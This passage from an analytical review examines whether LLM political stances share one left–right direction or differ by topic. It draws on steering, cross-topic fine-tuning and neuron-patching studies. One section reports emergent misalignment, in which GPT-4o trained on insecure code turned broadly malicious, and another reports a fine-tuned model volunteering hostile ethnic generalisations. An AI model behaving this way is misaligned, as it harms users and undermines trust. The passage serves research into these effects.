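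*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found that in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, left, centre and right positions fell roughly in order along a main direction, both on globalisation and on the economy. This pattern would appear whether the two topics shared one direction or each had its own.

### How much do two topics share?

"One direction" and "several directions" are the ends of a scale, and a short derivation gives a way to measure where a model falls on it. The derivation is not from any of these papers. Suppose the left–right direction for topic *t* is

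*w*ₜ = *a* *c* + *b* *u*ₜ,

where *c* is a direction common to all topics and *u*ₜ belongs to topic *t* alone. Each has length 1, all of them are at right angles to one another, and *a*² + *b*² = 1, so *w*ₜ also has length 1. For two topics *s* and *t*, the cosine is

*w*ₛ·*w*ₜ = *a*²(*c*·*c*) + *ab*(*c*·*u*ₜ) + *ab*(*u*ₛ·*c*) + *b*²(*u*ₛ·*u*ₜ) = *a*²,

because *c*·*c* is 1 and the other products are 0. Steering along *w*ₛ with strength α raises the score on topic *s* by α. It raises the score on topic *t* by α(*w*ₛ·*w*ₜ), which is α*a*². The cosine between two topics therefore predicts how far steering one will move the other.

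Suppose *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8 for both the minimum wage and gun control. The cosine between the two topics' directions is then 0.36, so steering along the wage direction far enough to move the wage score by 1 should move the gun score by 0.36. In a strictly topic-level model, the cosine would be near 0 and the gun score would not move. In a model with one direction for every topic, the cosine would be 1 and both scores would move equally. Researchers can test the prediction by measuring the cosine from activations and the movement from answers. If the cosine were 0.36 but the gun score moved as much as the wage score, something other than these two directions would have to connect the topics.

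At layer 28 of Llama 3 8B, the left-wing ends of the economic and civil dimensions have a cosine of 0.17, so steering one would move the other by about a sixth as much. This looks like a real overlap when compared with random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whose cosines are typically about 0.016 in absolute value. A fair comparison would also include the cosine with a non-political contrast, such as formal against informal writing, because activations don't spread evenly in all directions and statements by GPT-4o may share a style as well as a political side.

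The same arithmetic shows why steering along a party direction reveals so little about sharing. Members of one party tend to agree on many issues, so a probe trained on party may find something close to the average of the separate topic directions. With *n* topics, the cosine between that average and any one topic is √(*a*² + *b*²/*n*). If an activation's lean lies entirely along one topic's direction, removing the average direction leaves 1 − *a*² − *b*²/*n* of it. For nine topics, the number in Kim and colleagues' essays:

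| Shared part (*a*²) | Movement on one topic from steering one | Movement on each topic from steering the average | Lean that survives removing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 on the others | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 on the others | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 on the others | 1 | 0 |

Steering along the average of the nine topic directions moves every topic the same way even if those directions share nothing, so the positive effect on every issue in the essays is consistent with both explanations. Ablation distinguishes them better, because removing a party direction that only averages separate topic directions should leave most of the lean on each topic. The mixed results of Tam's ablations look more like the middle row than either extreme, but a handful of completions is too few to estimate *a*² reliably.

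The model in the table is deliberately simple. The size of the shared part probably varies by topic. The cosine between two topics is then the product of their shared parts, and it can be negative if one topic's shared part points the other way. Later layers also don't respond in proportion to every push, so it is best to test small pushes.

A model that predicts human writing well should have a middle value. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) surveyed people's positions on several issues and found that the largest pattern of variation ran from liberal to conservative, and positions on every issue lined up with it in the same direction. But a second pattern accounted for almost as much variation, and many participants didn't take the same side on every issue. To predict what each of these people will say next, a model trained on their writing would need both a part shared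 across issues and parts specific to each issue. This would be true even if the model's own default stances had come entirely from the text on each topic.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses fine-tuning to look for the same division in a model's individual neurons. A later section covers this paper.

### Other tasks and other languages

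A direction that represents a general political tendency should affect more than essays. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) takes the lawmaker-based directions that Kim and colleagues' method finds and tests them on three other tasks in small Llama and Qwen models.

In the first, the model judged whether each of 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 7B labeled more statements conservative when steered left and more of them liberal when steered right. The correlation between steering strength and the labels had an absolute value between 0.72 and 0.99, depending on how many heads Zhang steered. Qwen 2.5 7B mostly did the same. A person who moved left might also label more statements conservative, since more of politics would then be to their right.

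Llama 3.1 8B did the reverse in four of five settings, labelling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests that this model doesn't distinguish its own ideology from its perception of bias. Steering may also simply have made the word "liberal" more likely, regardless of the statement. Either way, the same procedure can have opposite effects on the same task in two versions of Llama, so a direction that predicts lawmakers' ideology isn't guaranteed to steer a model predictably left or right.

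The second task was a simulated vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, in which the prompt told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative. When answering as liberals, the models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. When they answered as conservatives, steering right made Llama 3.1 choose Trump more often, as expected, but made Llama 2 choose Biden more often. Qwen's choices hardly changed. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures.

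The voting task is a weak test of that conclusion. Whether a liberal would choose Biden or Trump is close to a factual question, and a model can answer it correctly without taking a political stance. If steering changed the model's own stance but not what it has learned about American voters, the answer should stay the same. Asking the model to vote without an assigned persona would have been more informative.

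In the third task, Llama 2 rewrote the 240 statements to make them neutral. GPT-5 judged that the rewrites moved left when Zhang steered the model left and right when she steered it right. In rewriting a statement about transgender rights, for example, the left-steered model added a reference to "systemic oppression", while the right-steered model became incoherent. The lawmakers' direction affects rewriting as well as essays, which supports the idea that it influences how the model frames political text in general, though the statements' six subjects were all standard party disputes.

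Directions learned in English also have some effect in other languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used directions found from English statements to steer Llama 3.1 8B on the Political Compass Test. Steering moved the model's position the intended way in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but it made many answers unusable in some languages. At a medium strength, steering left in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, so the remaining answers are a poor basis for estimating a political position. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) finds a direction for each language and then rotates them all into a common space, which would be unnecessary if every language already used the same direction.

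These results show that left and right have something in common across languages, but not necessarily across topics, because the Turkish and English versions of a direction that covered only taxes would also match.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for overlap by identifying the entries in Llama 3 8B's last-layer activations that best distinguished statements fitting a persona from statements that didn't. Four political personas (conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and opposed to LGBTQ rights) shared 9.42% of the 4,096 entries, and each had another 2.05% to 5.54% to itself. The shared entries can't be a left–right direction in any simple sense, because they distinguish the liberal persona as well as the conservative one. They may just mark the subject as politics. The study is correlational, as Cintas and colleagues acknowledge,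 so it doesn't show that any of these entries affect what the model writes.

### Changing an answer and causing it

The steering experiments all show that steering along a direction can change a model's answers, but not that the direction causes the answers the model gives by default. Telling a model to answer as a Republican also changes its answers, but that doesn't mean its usual stances come from a similar hidden instruction.

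The size of the push is also a problem. Tam moved activations by 15% to 30% of their length, but the average Republican and Democratic tweets in her data are only about 0.17 apart along the party direction. For example, if an activation had a length of 5, the smallest push would be 0.75, more than four times that gap. A change that large may produce behaviour that the model's normal activations never would. Stronger steering often makes text incoherent, and did so in several of these studies. This is a sign that the activations have left their usual range.

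A model's position on the direction may reveal little about its default output. In a follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured where each fell on the party direction. The sentences covered political issues, history, science and everyday subjects such as cooking a steak. Positive scores are on the Republican side, and the post-trained model averaged 0.169, further right than the average tweet by a Republican in Congress, which had scored 0.080. Yet the model's completions were balanced, and on political subjects it usually listed arguments from both sides.

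Tam argues that post-training cut the connection between the party direction and the model's output but left the direction intact. Some connection must remain, because steering the same post-trained model changed its completions. A simpler possibility is that zero isn't the neutral point for these sentences. The scores were nearly all positive, even though many of the sentences had nothing to do with party politics, so the offset may come from the prompt's format, which differs from that of a tweet.

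If so, standard ablation isn't neutral either. Setting the score to zero would move a typical prompt slightly towards the Democratic side, which might account for some of the liberal framing that survived in the earlier experiment. A safer method is to replace the score with its average over non-political prompts, *q*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* − *q*)*w*.

The sparse autoencoder features also suggest that a model can represent partisanship without using it. In the base model, the five political features were active on some of the 84 sentences, such as one about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In the post-trained model, none of them was active on any of the sentences. The features that best describe partisan tweets therefore don't seem to contribute to these default completions, at least when Tam measured them, just before the model began to write.

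This doesn't explain the default lean, because these completions didn't have one. Tam suggests that other studies may have found a left lean because they forced models to choose between fixed answers. That can't be the full explanation, since models have also leaned left in free-text studies, but Tam's suggestion does mean that an experiment on the cause of the lean has to use questions where the lean appears.

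Such an experiment could start with a model that favours both a higher minimum wage and stricter gun control by default. Researchers would find a direction using only text about wages, set the model's score on that direction to the neutral average, and measure the probabilities of opposed answers on both topics. If support for both policies weakened, a shared direction would be helping to produce both stances. If only the wage stance changed, the direction would be specific to wages. If neither changed, the direction would probably just represent who tends to say what. Changing the score on a non-political direction by the same amount would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. None of the studies described here ran this test, and most steered with directions that already combined many topics.

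## Does training a model on one topic change its stance on others?

If researchers train a model to oppose a higher minimum wage and it also becomes more favourable to gun rights, something must connect the two stances. The global explanation predicts such a connection and the strict topic-level explanation rules it out, so training a model on one topic and measuring its stance on others is the most direct behavioural test between them. Researchers can run this test without access to the original training data or a theory of what a direction inside the model represents. They do need training data that stay on one topic, and a way to tell a political shift from the general disturbance that any fine-tuning can cause.

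### Six topics, two sides

The first clear result came from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They built IDEOINST, a set of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They started with Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 write more until each topic had at least 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, without naming a political side.

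The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on up to about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five topics. GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers as left, neutral or right. The table shows the results of training on right-leaning answers about immigration. Each score, calculated from the published figures, is the share of left answers minus the share of right answers, so 1 means that every answer leaned left.

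| Topic | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration (trained) | 0.29 | −0.87 | 0.02 | −0.88 |
| Crime and guns | 0.11 | −0.64 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Economy | 0.78 | −0.62 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Gender and sexuality | 0.85 | −0.40 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.82 | −0.53 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Science | 0.52 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

After training on right-leaning answers about immigration, GPT-3.5 moved right on every topic. Llama moved right on three of the five untrained topics, but left on guns. Training on immigration affected Llama's other stances unusually weakly, whereas training on right-leaning answers about race moved its score on guns to −0.39. Still, if a single left–right quantity controlled every topic, training Llama to the right on one shouldn't move it left on another.

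Training GPT-3.5 on immigration reversed many of its answers to economic questions. It went from giving left-leaning answers to 87% of them to giving right-leaning answers to 75%. Only 4% of its answers were neutral before training, so a loss of refusals can't explain the change.

Training Llama on just 100 examples about gender changed its answers on race and the economy. When Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 examples with 52,000 ordinary training examples, the 1,000 still had a clear effect.

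The content of the training answers weakens the evidence for a global explanation. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to convey each side's principles and values, so an answer about immigration might appeal to personal responsibility or respect for the law, which also bear on guns. The model may have learned these principles and applied them to other topics. That would still be evidence against the strict topic-level explanation, but it wouldn't require the model to have a general political character.

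Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, kept training and test topics further apart. They divided survey questions into four broad domains, trained on three and tested on the fourth. They trained one copy of each model on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other copy on feedback from an audience with those proportions reversed.

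The two copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave different answers to 39.8% of questions in the excluded domains. Some of that difference could be chance, because two copies trained on the same feedback would also differ a little. But the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers in every run, and the gap between the copies was from about two thirds to more than four fifths as large as when no domain was excluded. Mistral 7B showed a stable effect mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of the effect in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B varied with the domain and the prompt. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that issues are linked differently in each model, and that fine-tuning doesn't simply move a model along one ideological dimension.

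### Two hundred economics answers

The economics experiment by Graham and colleagues used training data that was much less overtly political. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions, such as what determines the best tax base. For that question, the right-leaning answer favoured taxing consumption, the left-leaning answer favoured taxing capital income and wealth, and the balanced answer weighed efficiency against equity. All the answers were written in dry academic prose and could be defended on the facts.

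The researchers then asked about ten other subjects, from criminal justice to cultural taste. A language model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question *p* on subject *k*, the shift is

Δₖ(*p*) = *s*ₖ(*p*, fine-tuned model) − *s*ₖ(*p*, original model),

where each *s*ₖ is an average over repeated answers. *Breadth* is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. *Amplification* is how far the shift exceeds what the original model does when its prompt merely contains five of the training examples, a technique called few-shot prompting.

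Training on right-leaning economics moved the average score on the ten subjects by −0.19, and training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.17. On criminal justice the shifts were −0.32 and +0.20. Even answers about holidays and food moved, but answers to the control questions about hobbies and games barely did, so the training hadn't just changed every answer. The pattern also held without a judge, when the models had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions. The left-trained model chose the left-coded option 84% of the time, and the right-trained model chose it 23% of the time.

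The balanced answers moved the model slightly to the right, by about 0.05 on average. Part of the rightward shift may therefore come from the subject or the academic tone, so the difference between the left-trained and right-trained models is the safer measure.

The effect also appeared with data that a company might use, so a developer could shift a model's political stance unintentionally. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance produced shifts of −0.14 and +0.13, depending on the slant of the answers. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy that emphasized diversity and inclusion moved the model left by 0.15.

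Three other results limit the finding:

- **Tone.** Rewriting the economics answers in the usual style of a chat assistant, with the same content, cut the rightward shift by more than a third and the leftward one by about a sixth.
- **Model.** In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09. Balanced economics moved it by −0.06, so on this measure the right-leaning slant added nothing. It did add something on the forced-choice questions, where Gemma chose the left option 21% of the time after right-leaning training and 32% after balanced training.
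- **Dilution.** When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of neutral examples, GPT-4.1's leftward shift fell by about half but remained significant on all ten subjects. The rightward shift almost disappeared, with a significant effect on only two.

Graham and colleagues attribute the last asymmetry to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which right-leaning training has to overcome.

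### Examples in the prompt

The comparison with few-shot prompting is more informative than the average shifts. The last column below is calculated from the published figures for each subject, so its values differ slightly from the averages above.

| | Shift on new economics questions | Average shift on the ten other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on right-leaning answers | −0.26 | −0.21 |
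| Five right-leaning answers in the prompt | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on left-leaning answers | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Five left-leaning answers in the prompt | +0.17 | +0.15 |

With right-leaning examples in its prompt, the original GPT-4.1 gave right-leaning answers on economics but hardly changed on other topics, even though the prompt told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. The model can therefore combine free-market economics with its usual answers on everything else, as many real economists do. Fine-tuning on similar examples changed its answers on other topics too. With left-leaning examples, the prompt alone did so.

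One possible reason is that safety training blocks some right-coded answers when a model is prompted but has less effect after fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues found some support for this using 85 prompts that tested for far-right views and 85 for far-left ones, many of which pushed the model towards an extreme answer. On the far-right set, extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics, but it rose to 0.28 after balanced economics too. On the far-left set, it rose from 0.11 to 0.37 after left-leaning economics and to 0.31 after right-leaning economics. Much of the increase seems to come from the model becoming easier to push in any direction.

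When given eight neutral requests for an opinion about a social group or issue, however, the right-trained model volunteered extreme views in 28% of its answers, mostly hostile generalisations about ethnic groups. The original and balanced models never did, and the left-trained model did in about 1%. Weaker safeguards may have allowed these answers, but the slant of the economics data must have contributed, because training on balanced data had no such effect.

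### Sports teams

A change in political answers doesn't by itself show that a model has moved left or right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. He predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

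Both models changed, but mostly in the same way. On nine questions with answers from 0 to 9, they supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. Both often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a 0, where the original gave it a 5. When Terry asked them to explain unusual ratings, they sometimes wrote nonsense or contradicted themselves. For example, one defended a rating of 1 for gay marriage by calling marriage equality a basic human right.

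Terry offers two explanations. The original model usually denied having opinions and the training rewarded blunt ones, so the trained models may just have learned to express opinions. Or they may have become less coherent, in which case the wider spread of answers is noise. Without the second model, a reader could have taken the coastal model's support for abortion as proof of a liberal shift. Such studies therefore need data from both sides and a neutral control, which Graham and colleagues had.

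The result is only weak evidence against the global explanation. People's favourite teams are only weakly related to their politics, and nobody has 99 favourite teams, so the examples didn't describe a recognisable character. Graham and colleagues also trained models on answers about musical taste, which revealed much more about the speaker. Training GPT-4.1 to prefer country music and "real" instruments moved it right, while training it to prefer hip-hop and pop moved it left.

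The third musical character is a snobbish admirer of classical music. Training on its answers moved the model right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10). A single left–right shift across all topics can't explain these opposite movements. An elderly professor with traditional manners and a fondness for nature might well hold this mixture of views.

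### A change of character

The persona account attributes these results to what the training answers reveal about the person giving them. Its main support comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training produces broad bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave malicious or harmful answers to 20% of a set of open questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

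In an important control, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, and the broad effect didn't appear. The code was the same, so the difference came from what it implied about the assistant's intentions. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly malicious, so the effect is more than a loss of refusals.

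Researchers have looked for the new character inside the model. A *persona vector* is a direction that represents a trait such as malice. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, obtain one by prompting a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, keeping only the answers that succeed, and subtracting the average activations:

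*v* = *h̄*⁺ − *h̄*⁻.

They then steer the model along *v* in the way the previous section described.

There is causal evidence that such directions matter in emergently misaligned models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice or insecure code. One feature that became more active usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

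Like Marks and colleagues, they suppose that the characters come from pre-training. Fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters make the training answers more likely, and the model then also shows those characters' other behaviour. But Wang and colleagues found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. Different datasets activated different combinations of these features, so even here it is a simplification to speak of "one character".

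### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

Training a model on economics can change its stance on other topics, and the usual explanation is that a broad change is simpler than a narrow one, even if changing only its economics would reduce the training loss just as well. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that the weights must already contain ways of producing malicious answers about medicine or politics, because narrow training can't create them from nothing. A shift along a persona direction makes many of these answers available at once. A narrow change would also need a condition that limits it to one subject. Graham and colleagues cite experiments by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which the broad solution was easier for the model.

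The model from the first section, *s*(*t*) = *g* + *d*(*t*), makes the argument more exact. This calculation isn't from any of the papers. Suppose that training has to move the stances on *n* topics by the same amount, Δ, and that it finds the smallest change that does so, measured by the sum of squares. If the global lean moves by γ, each of the *n* topic terms must supply the remaining Δ − γ, so the total is

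γ² + *n*(Δ − γ)².

Suppose training shifts a model's stance on each of *n* topics by Δ, and γ of that shift comes from a change in the global lean *g*, which affects every topic. The rest comes from a separate change of Δ − γ for each training topic. The total squared change, γ² + *n*(Δ − γ)², is smallest when γ = *n*Δ/(*n* + 1). With one training topic, half of the shift therefore spreads to every other topic. With nine, 90% does, because one change to *g* shifts all nine at once. If the training topics also share a term, such as a general view of economics, that term absorbs part of the shift and less than half spreads to topics outside the group.

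The calculation assumes that a global term already exists and is as easy to change as the others. Researchers could use IDEOINST to test its prediction that training a model on a thousand answers spread over five topics shifts its stance on the sixth more than training it on a thousand answers about one topic.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for malice. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers, and the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply instructed to be evil did not show this pattern.

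The format of the training data mattered as well as its meaning. With the same content, data written as requests for advice produced much more misalignment than data written as computer code, and the difference in format changed the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the internal misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

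Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to an evil character. Their results are evidence against a complete switch that affects every prompt equally, but weaker evidence against a partial one, since a character could be more active on prompts that resemble the training prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that results can be fragile. A few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers.

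No one has published the same distance analysis for political fine-tuning. If the effect of training on economics steadily weakens as questions become less similar to economics, the correct explanation is between topic-level and global, with similar topics linked and distant ones nearly independent. Graham and colleagues' results don't obviously fit this pattern, since training on right-leaning economics shifted the model's stance on criminal justice more than on most subjects. However, topics that seem distant to a person may be close in a model's activations.

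Right-trained models also became slightly more likely to choose "right" over "left" in questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, and left-trained models became more likely to choose "left". Adopting a character or a set of political views wouldn't explain this, since conservatives presumably have no preference for right turns. At least some of the spread seems to come from associations between words.

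### Testing for a single identity

To show that one latent identity carries a political shift, researchers would have to find it inside the model and intervene on it. They could extract a conservative persona vector from the original model, fine-tune that model on right-leaning economics, and check four things:

1. The fine-tuned model's activations should move along the vector on questions about guns or policing, which were absent from the training.
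2. Removing that movement should cancel the shifts on all of those topics together, while most of the new economics remains.
3. Adding the same movement to the original model should reproduce the shifts, including their relative sizes.
4. The same vector should work for models trained on workplace policy or music.

If removing the movement cancelled the shift on guns but not on policing, separate links between topics would better explain the result. The test would also need the usual controls, which are a push along a non-political direction and a separate count of refusals.

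As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this for politics, and Graham and colleagues leave it to future work. Their evidence for an inferred identity is that the models' answers read like those of consistent characters. This is suggestive, but it depends on the reader's judgment. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* comes closest, but it looks at individual neurons instead of a persona. The next section examines it.

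An easier test needs no access to the model's activations. Like the control in the insecure-code experiment, it would keep the training answers the same but change the request, so that the user asks for a conservative economist's view and gets the same right-leaning answers on economics. The answers would then not be evidence of the assistant's own outlook. If the shift on other topics disappeared, it must have come from the model's inferences about the speaker. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives some reason to expect a smaller shift, because in its experiments the effects of training spread less widely when the accompanying instructions put the model in a state further from its default persona.

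### Pre-training covers every topic

Defenders of the topic-level explanation mainly reply that these experiments show that changes can spread through a model, but not how its original lean arose. When a model is fine-tuned only on economics, its stance on any other topic, such as guns, is free to move because nothing in the data penalises the change. Pre-training includes text about guns, wages, policing and almost everything else, so it would counteract a general shift that made the model worse at predicting the text on any of these topics.

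In the simple model, if the text on each topic fully determines *s*(*t*), the topic term *d*(*t*) makes up the difference between that stance and the global lean *g*. For example, if *g* is 0.3 and the text on a topic favours a stance of −0.1, *d*(*t*) settles at −0.4. The stance then follows the text on that topic, as in the topic-level explanation, but later training could still move *g*. A language model could therefore learn its stances topic by topic in pre-training and still shift on other topics when it is fine-tuned on one.

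The effect of dilution partly supports this reply. Adding an equal amount of neutral data weakened the spread to other topics, even though that data contained no arguments about them. Text that took the opposite side on those topics would probably weaken it further.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo 3's pre-training, and these vectors still steered the finished assistant. This shows that directions able to shift a model's behaviour across topics exist early in training. But the vectors were for malice, flattery, rudeness and humour, not political outlook, and being able to steer a model with a vector doesn't necessarily mean that the vector determined the model's default behaviour.

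The reply is weaker for post-training, which is much more like these experiments. Post-training examples are few compared with the pre-training text, cover politics unevenly, and all present the same assistant. Chen and colleagues noticed that training Llama 2 on the 52,000 ordinary examples alone moved it left, although they caution that the set may contain some political content. A later section covers whether the ordinary assistant's character has a political lean of its own.

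## Do separate neurons hold general and topic-specific stances?

When training on immigration changes a model's answers about the economy, some part of the network must influence both. Jiayi Zhang, Shu Yang and colleagues look for that part among individual neurons in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They propose that a model has *general political neurons*, which influence its stance on every topic, and *topic-specific neurons*, which influence its stance on only one. Fine-tuning on a single topic would change both kinds, and the change in the general neurons would affect the model's stance on other topics. In the first section's formula, *s*(*t*) = *g* + *d*(*t*), the general neurons would hold *g* and each topic's own neurons would hold its *d*(*t*).

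### Finding the neurons

These neurons belong to the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. If *x* is the list of numbers that enters this network, its output is

*C*(σ(*Ax*) ⊙ *Bx*),

where *A*, *B* and *C* are matrices of weights, σ is a fixed function that acts on each number, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The expression in the outer brackets is a longer list, and each entry is one neuron's activation. The larger that activation is, the more of the neuron's own fixed vector the layer adds to its output. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

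The method comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, who compared a model's activations before and after safety training. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues compare left with right instead. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on IDEOINST, the six-topic set of slanted answers from the previous section, making a left and a right version for each topic. Both versions then read the same questions and answers. The score of neuron *i* on topic *t* is the typical size of the gap between its two activations:

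*D*ᵢ(*t*) = √( Σ (*a*ᵢ(right) − *a*ᵢ(left))² / *M* ),

where the sum runs over all *M* positions in the answers. If the gaps at four positions are 0.3, −0.4, 0 and 0, the score is √(0.25/4) = 0.25.

Let *N*ₜ be the neurons that score above a threshold γ on topic *t*. The general neurons are those that pass on all six topics, and the topic-specific neurons for *t* are the rest of *N*ₜ:

*G* = *N*₁ ∩ *N*₂ ∩ … ∩ *N*₆

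*T*ₜ = *N*ₜ \ *G*

In practice, γ is a percentage, and the researchers kept the top 5% of neurons on each topic. General neurons made up about 4.35% of each model and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. These shares add up to 5% because of the threshold, so they don't support the paper's suggestion that political neurons make up 5% of a model. The split is more informative, because about 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were also selected for the other five, whereas six unrelated lists of this length would probably not share a single neuron.

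The definition of "topic-specific" is loose, because a neuron that passes on five topics and narrowly fails on the sixth counts as topic-specific for all five. The six topic-specific sets together contain 3.9% of the model's neurons if none overlap, but only 0.78% if every neuron in them passes on five topics.

### Copying activations between models

A high score means that a neuron's activation changed, but the change may not have affected the answers. To test whether it did, the researchers used *activation patching*, which replaces the activations of chosen components with ones recorded from another run and leaves the rest of the model alone. They recorded the chosen neurons' activations in a right-leaning version of the model, inserted them into the original model, let it predict the next fragment of text, and repeated these steps until the answer was complete. GPT-4o-mini then labelled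 each answer left (−1) or right (1), the reverse of the signs used earlier, and the researchers used the average as the measure of the model's stance.

Before patching, all four models leaned left on every topic, except Llama 3.2 3B on crime. Copying the general neurons moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right on all topics. Copying the neurons specific to one topic shifted the model's stance substantially on that topic and a little on the others. The researchers think the shifts on other topics may reflect overlap between topics in the data. They report the same pattern in the other three models.

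This is causal evidence that the selected neurons can change a model's stance. It is weaker evidence that general and topic-specific neurons are distinct kinds, partly because the general set is almost seven times as large as each topic-specific one and might have a broader effect for that reason alone. The paper also doesn't describe a patching test with random neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran one in their safety study, using the same number of random neurons from each layer, and found no effect.

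The copied activations come from a right-leaning version of the model fine-tuned on topic *t*, but the paper doesn't specify whether *t* was always the topic of the question. If it was, the same neurons would help carry all six changes, but the test wouldn't show that a change learned from immigration affects the model's stance on the economy through them. Copying activations from the immigration version and asking about the economy would test this.

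### Freezing the general neurons

The second experiment bears more directly on the spread between topics. If general neurons carry it, a model that can't change them should learn a new stance on one topic and keep its old stances on the rest. The researchers' method, InhibitFT, fine-tunes the model on right-leaning answers while blocking updates to the general neurons' output weights. They measure the spread from training topic *j* as the typical shift on the other five topics:

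*R*ⱼ = √( ⅕ Σ (*s*(*i*) − *s*₀(*i*))² ),

where *s*₀(*i*) is the original stance on topic *i*, *s*(*i*) is the stance after training, and the sum leaves out topic *j*. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Training topic | Spread, ordinary fine-tuning | Spread, general neurons frozen | Spread, random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
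|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 20.6% for this model, but in the table the average spread falls from 0.63 to 0.42, a 33% reduction relative to the original spread. The absolute fall is 0.207 on the stance scale, so the researchers seem to have reported that as a percentage. The relative fall is 35% for Qwen 2.5 3B, 38% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 40% for Llama 3.2 3B. The figure reported for Llama 3.2 3B, 20.3%, matches neither the relative fall nor the absolute one (0.152). The abstract of the version published in July 2026 still gives the average as 20%.

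The method therefore works better than its headline figure suggests, but about two thirds of the spread remains. If the other five topics all shifted equally, a spread of 0.42 would mean that 21 of every 100 answers changed sides, compared with 31 after ordinary fine-tuning. Chance can't explain most of the remaining spread, because with 100 questions per topic it would typically produce a spread of at most about 0.14.

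The reduction in spread looks real. Freezing the general neurons lowered the spread in all 24 combinations of model and training topic, and the paper reports that the models still learned the new stance on the training topic. Freezing random neurons usually changed little. The exception is race in Llama 3.1 8B, where the spread rose from 0.517 to 0.717. The 0.717 is identical to the figure for the economy and may be a copying error. If it is correct, the results of single training runs can differ by as much as the average improvement.

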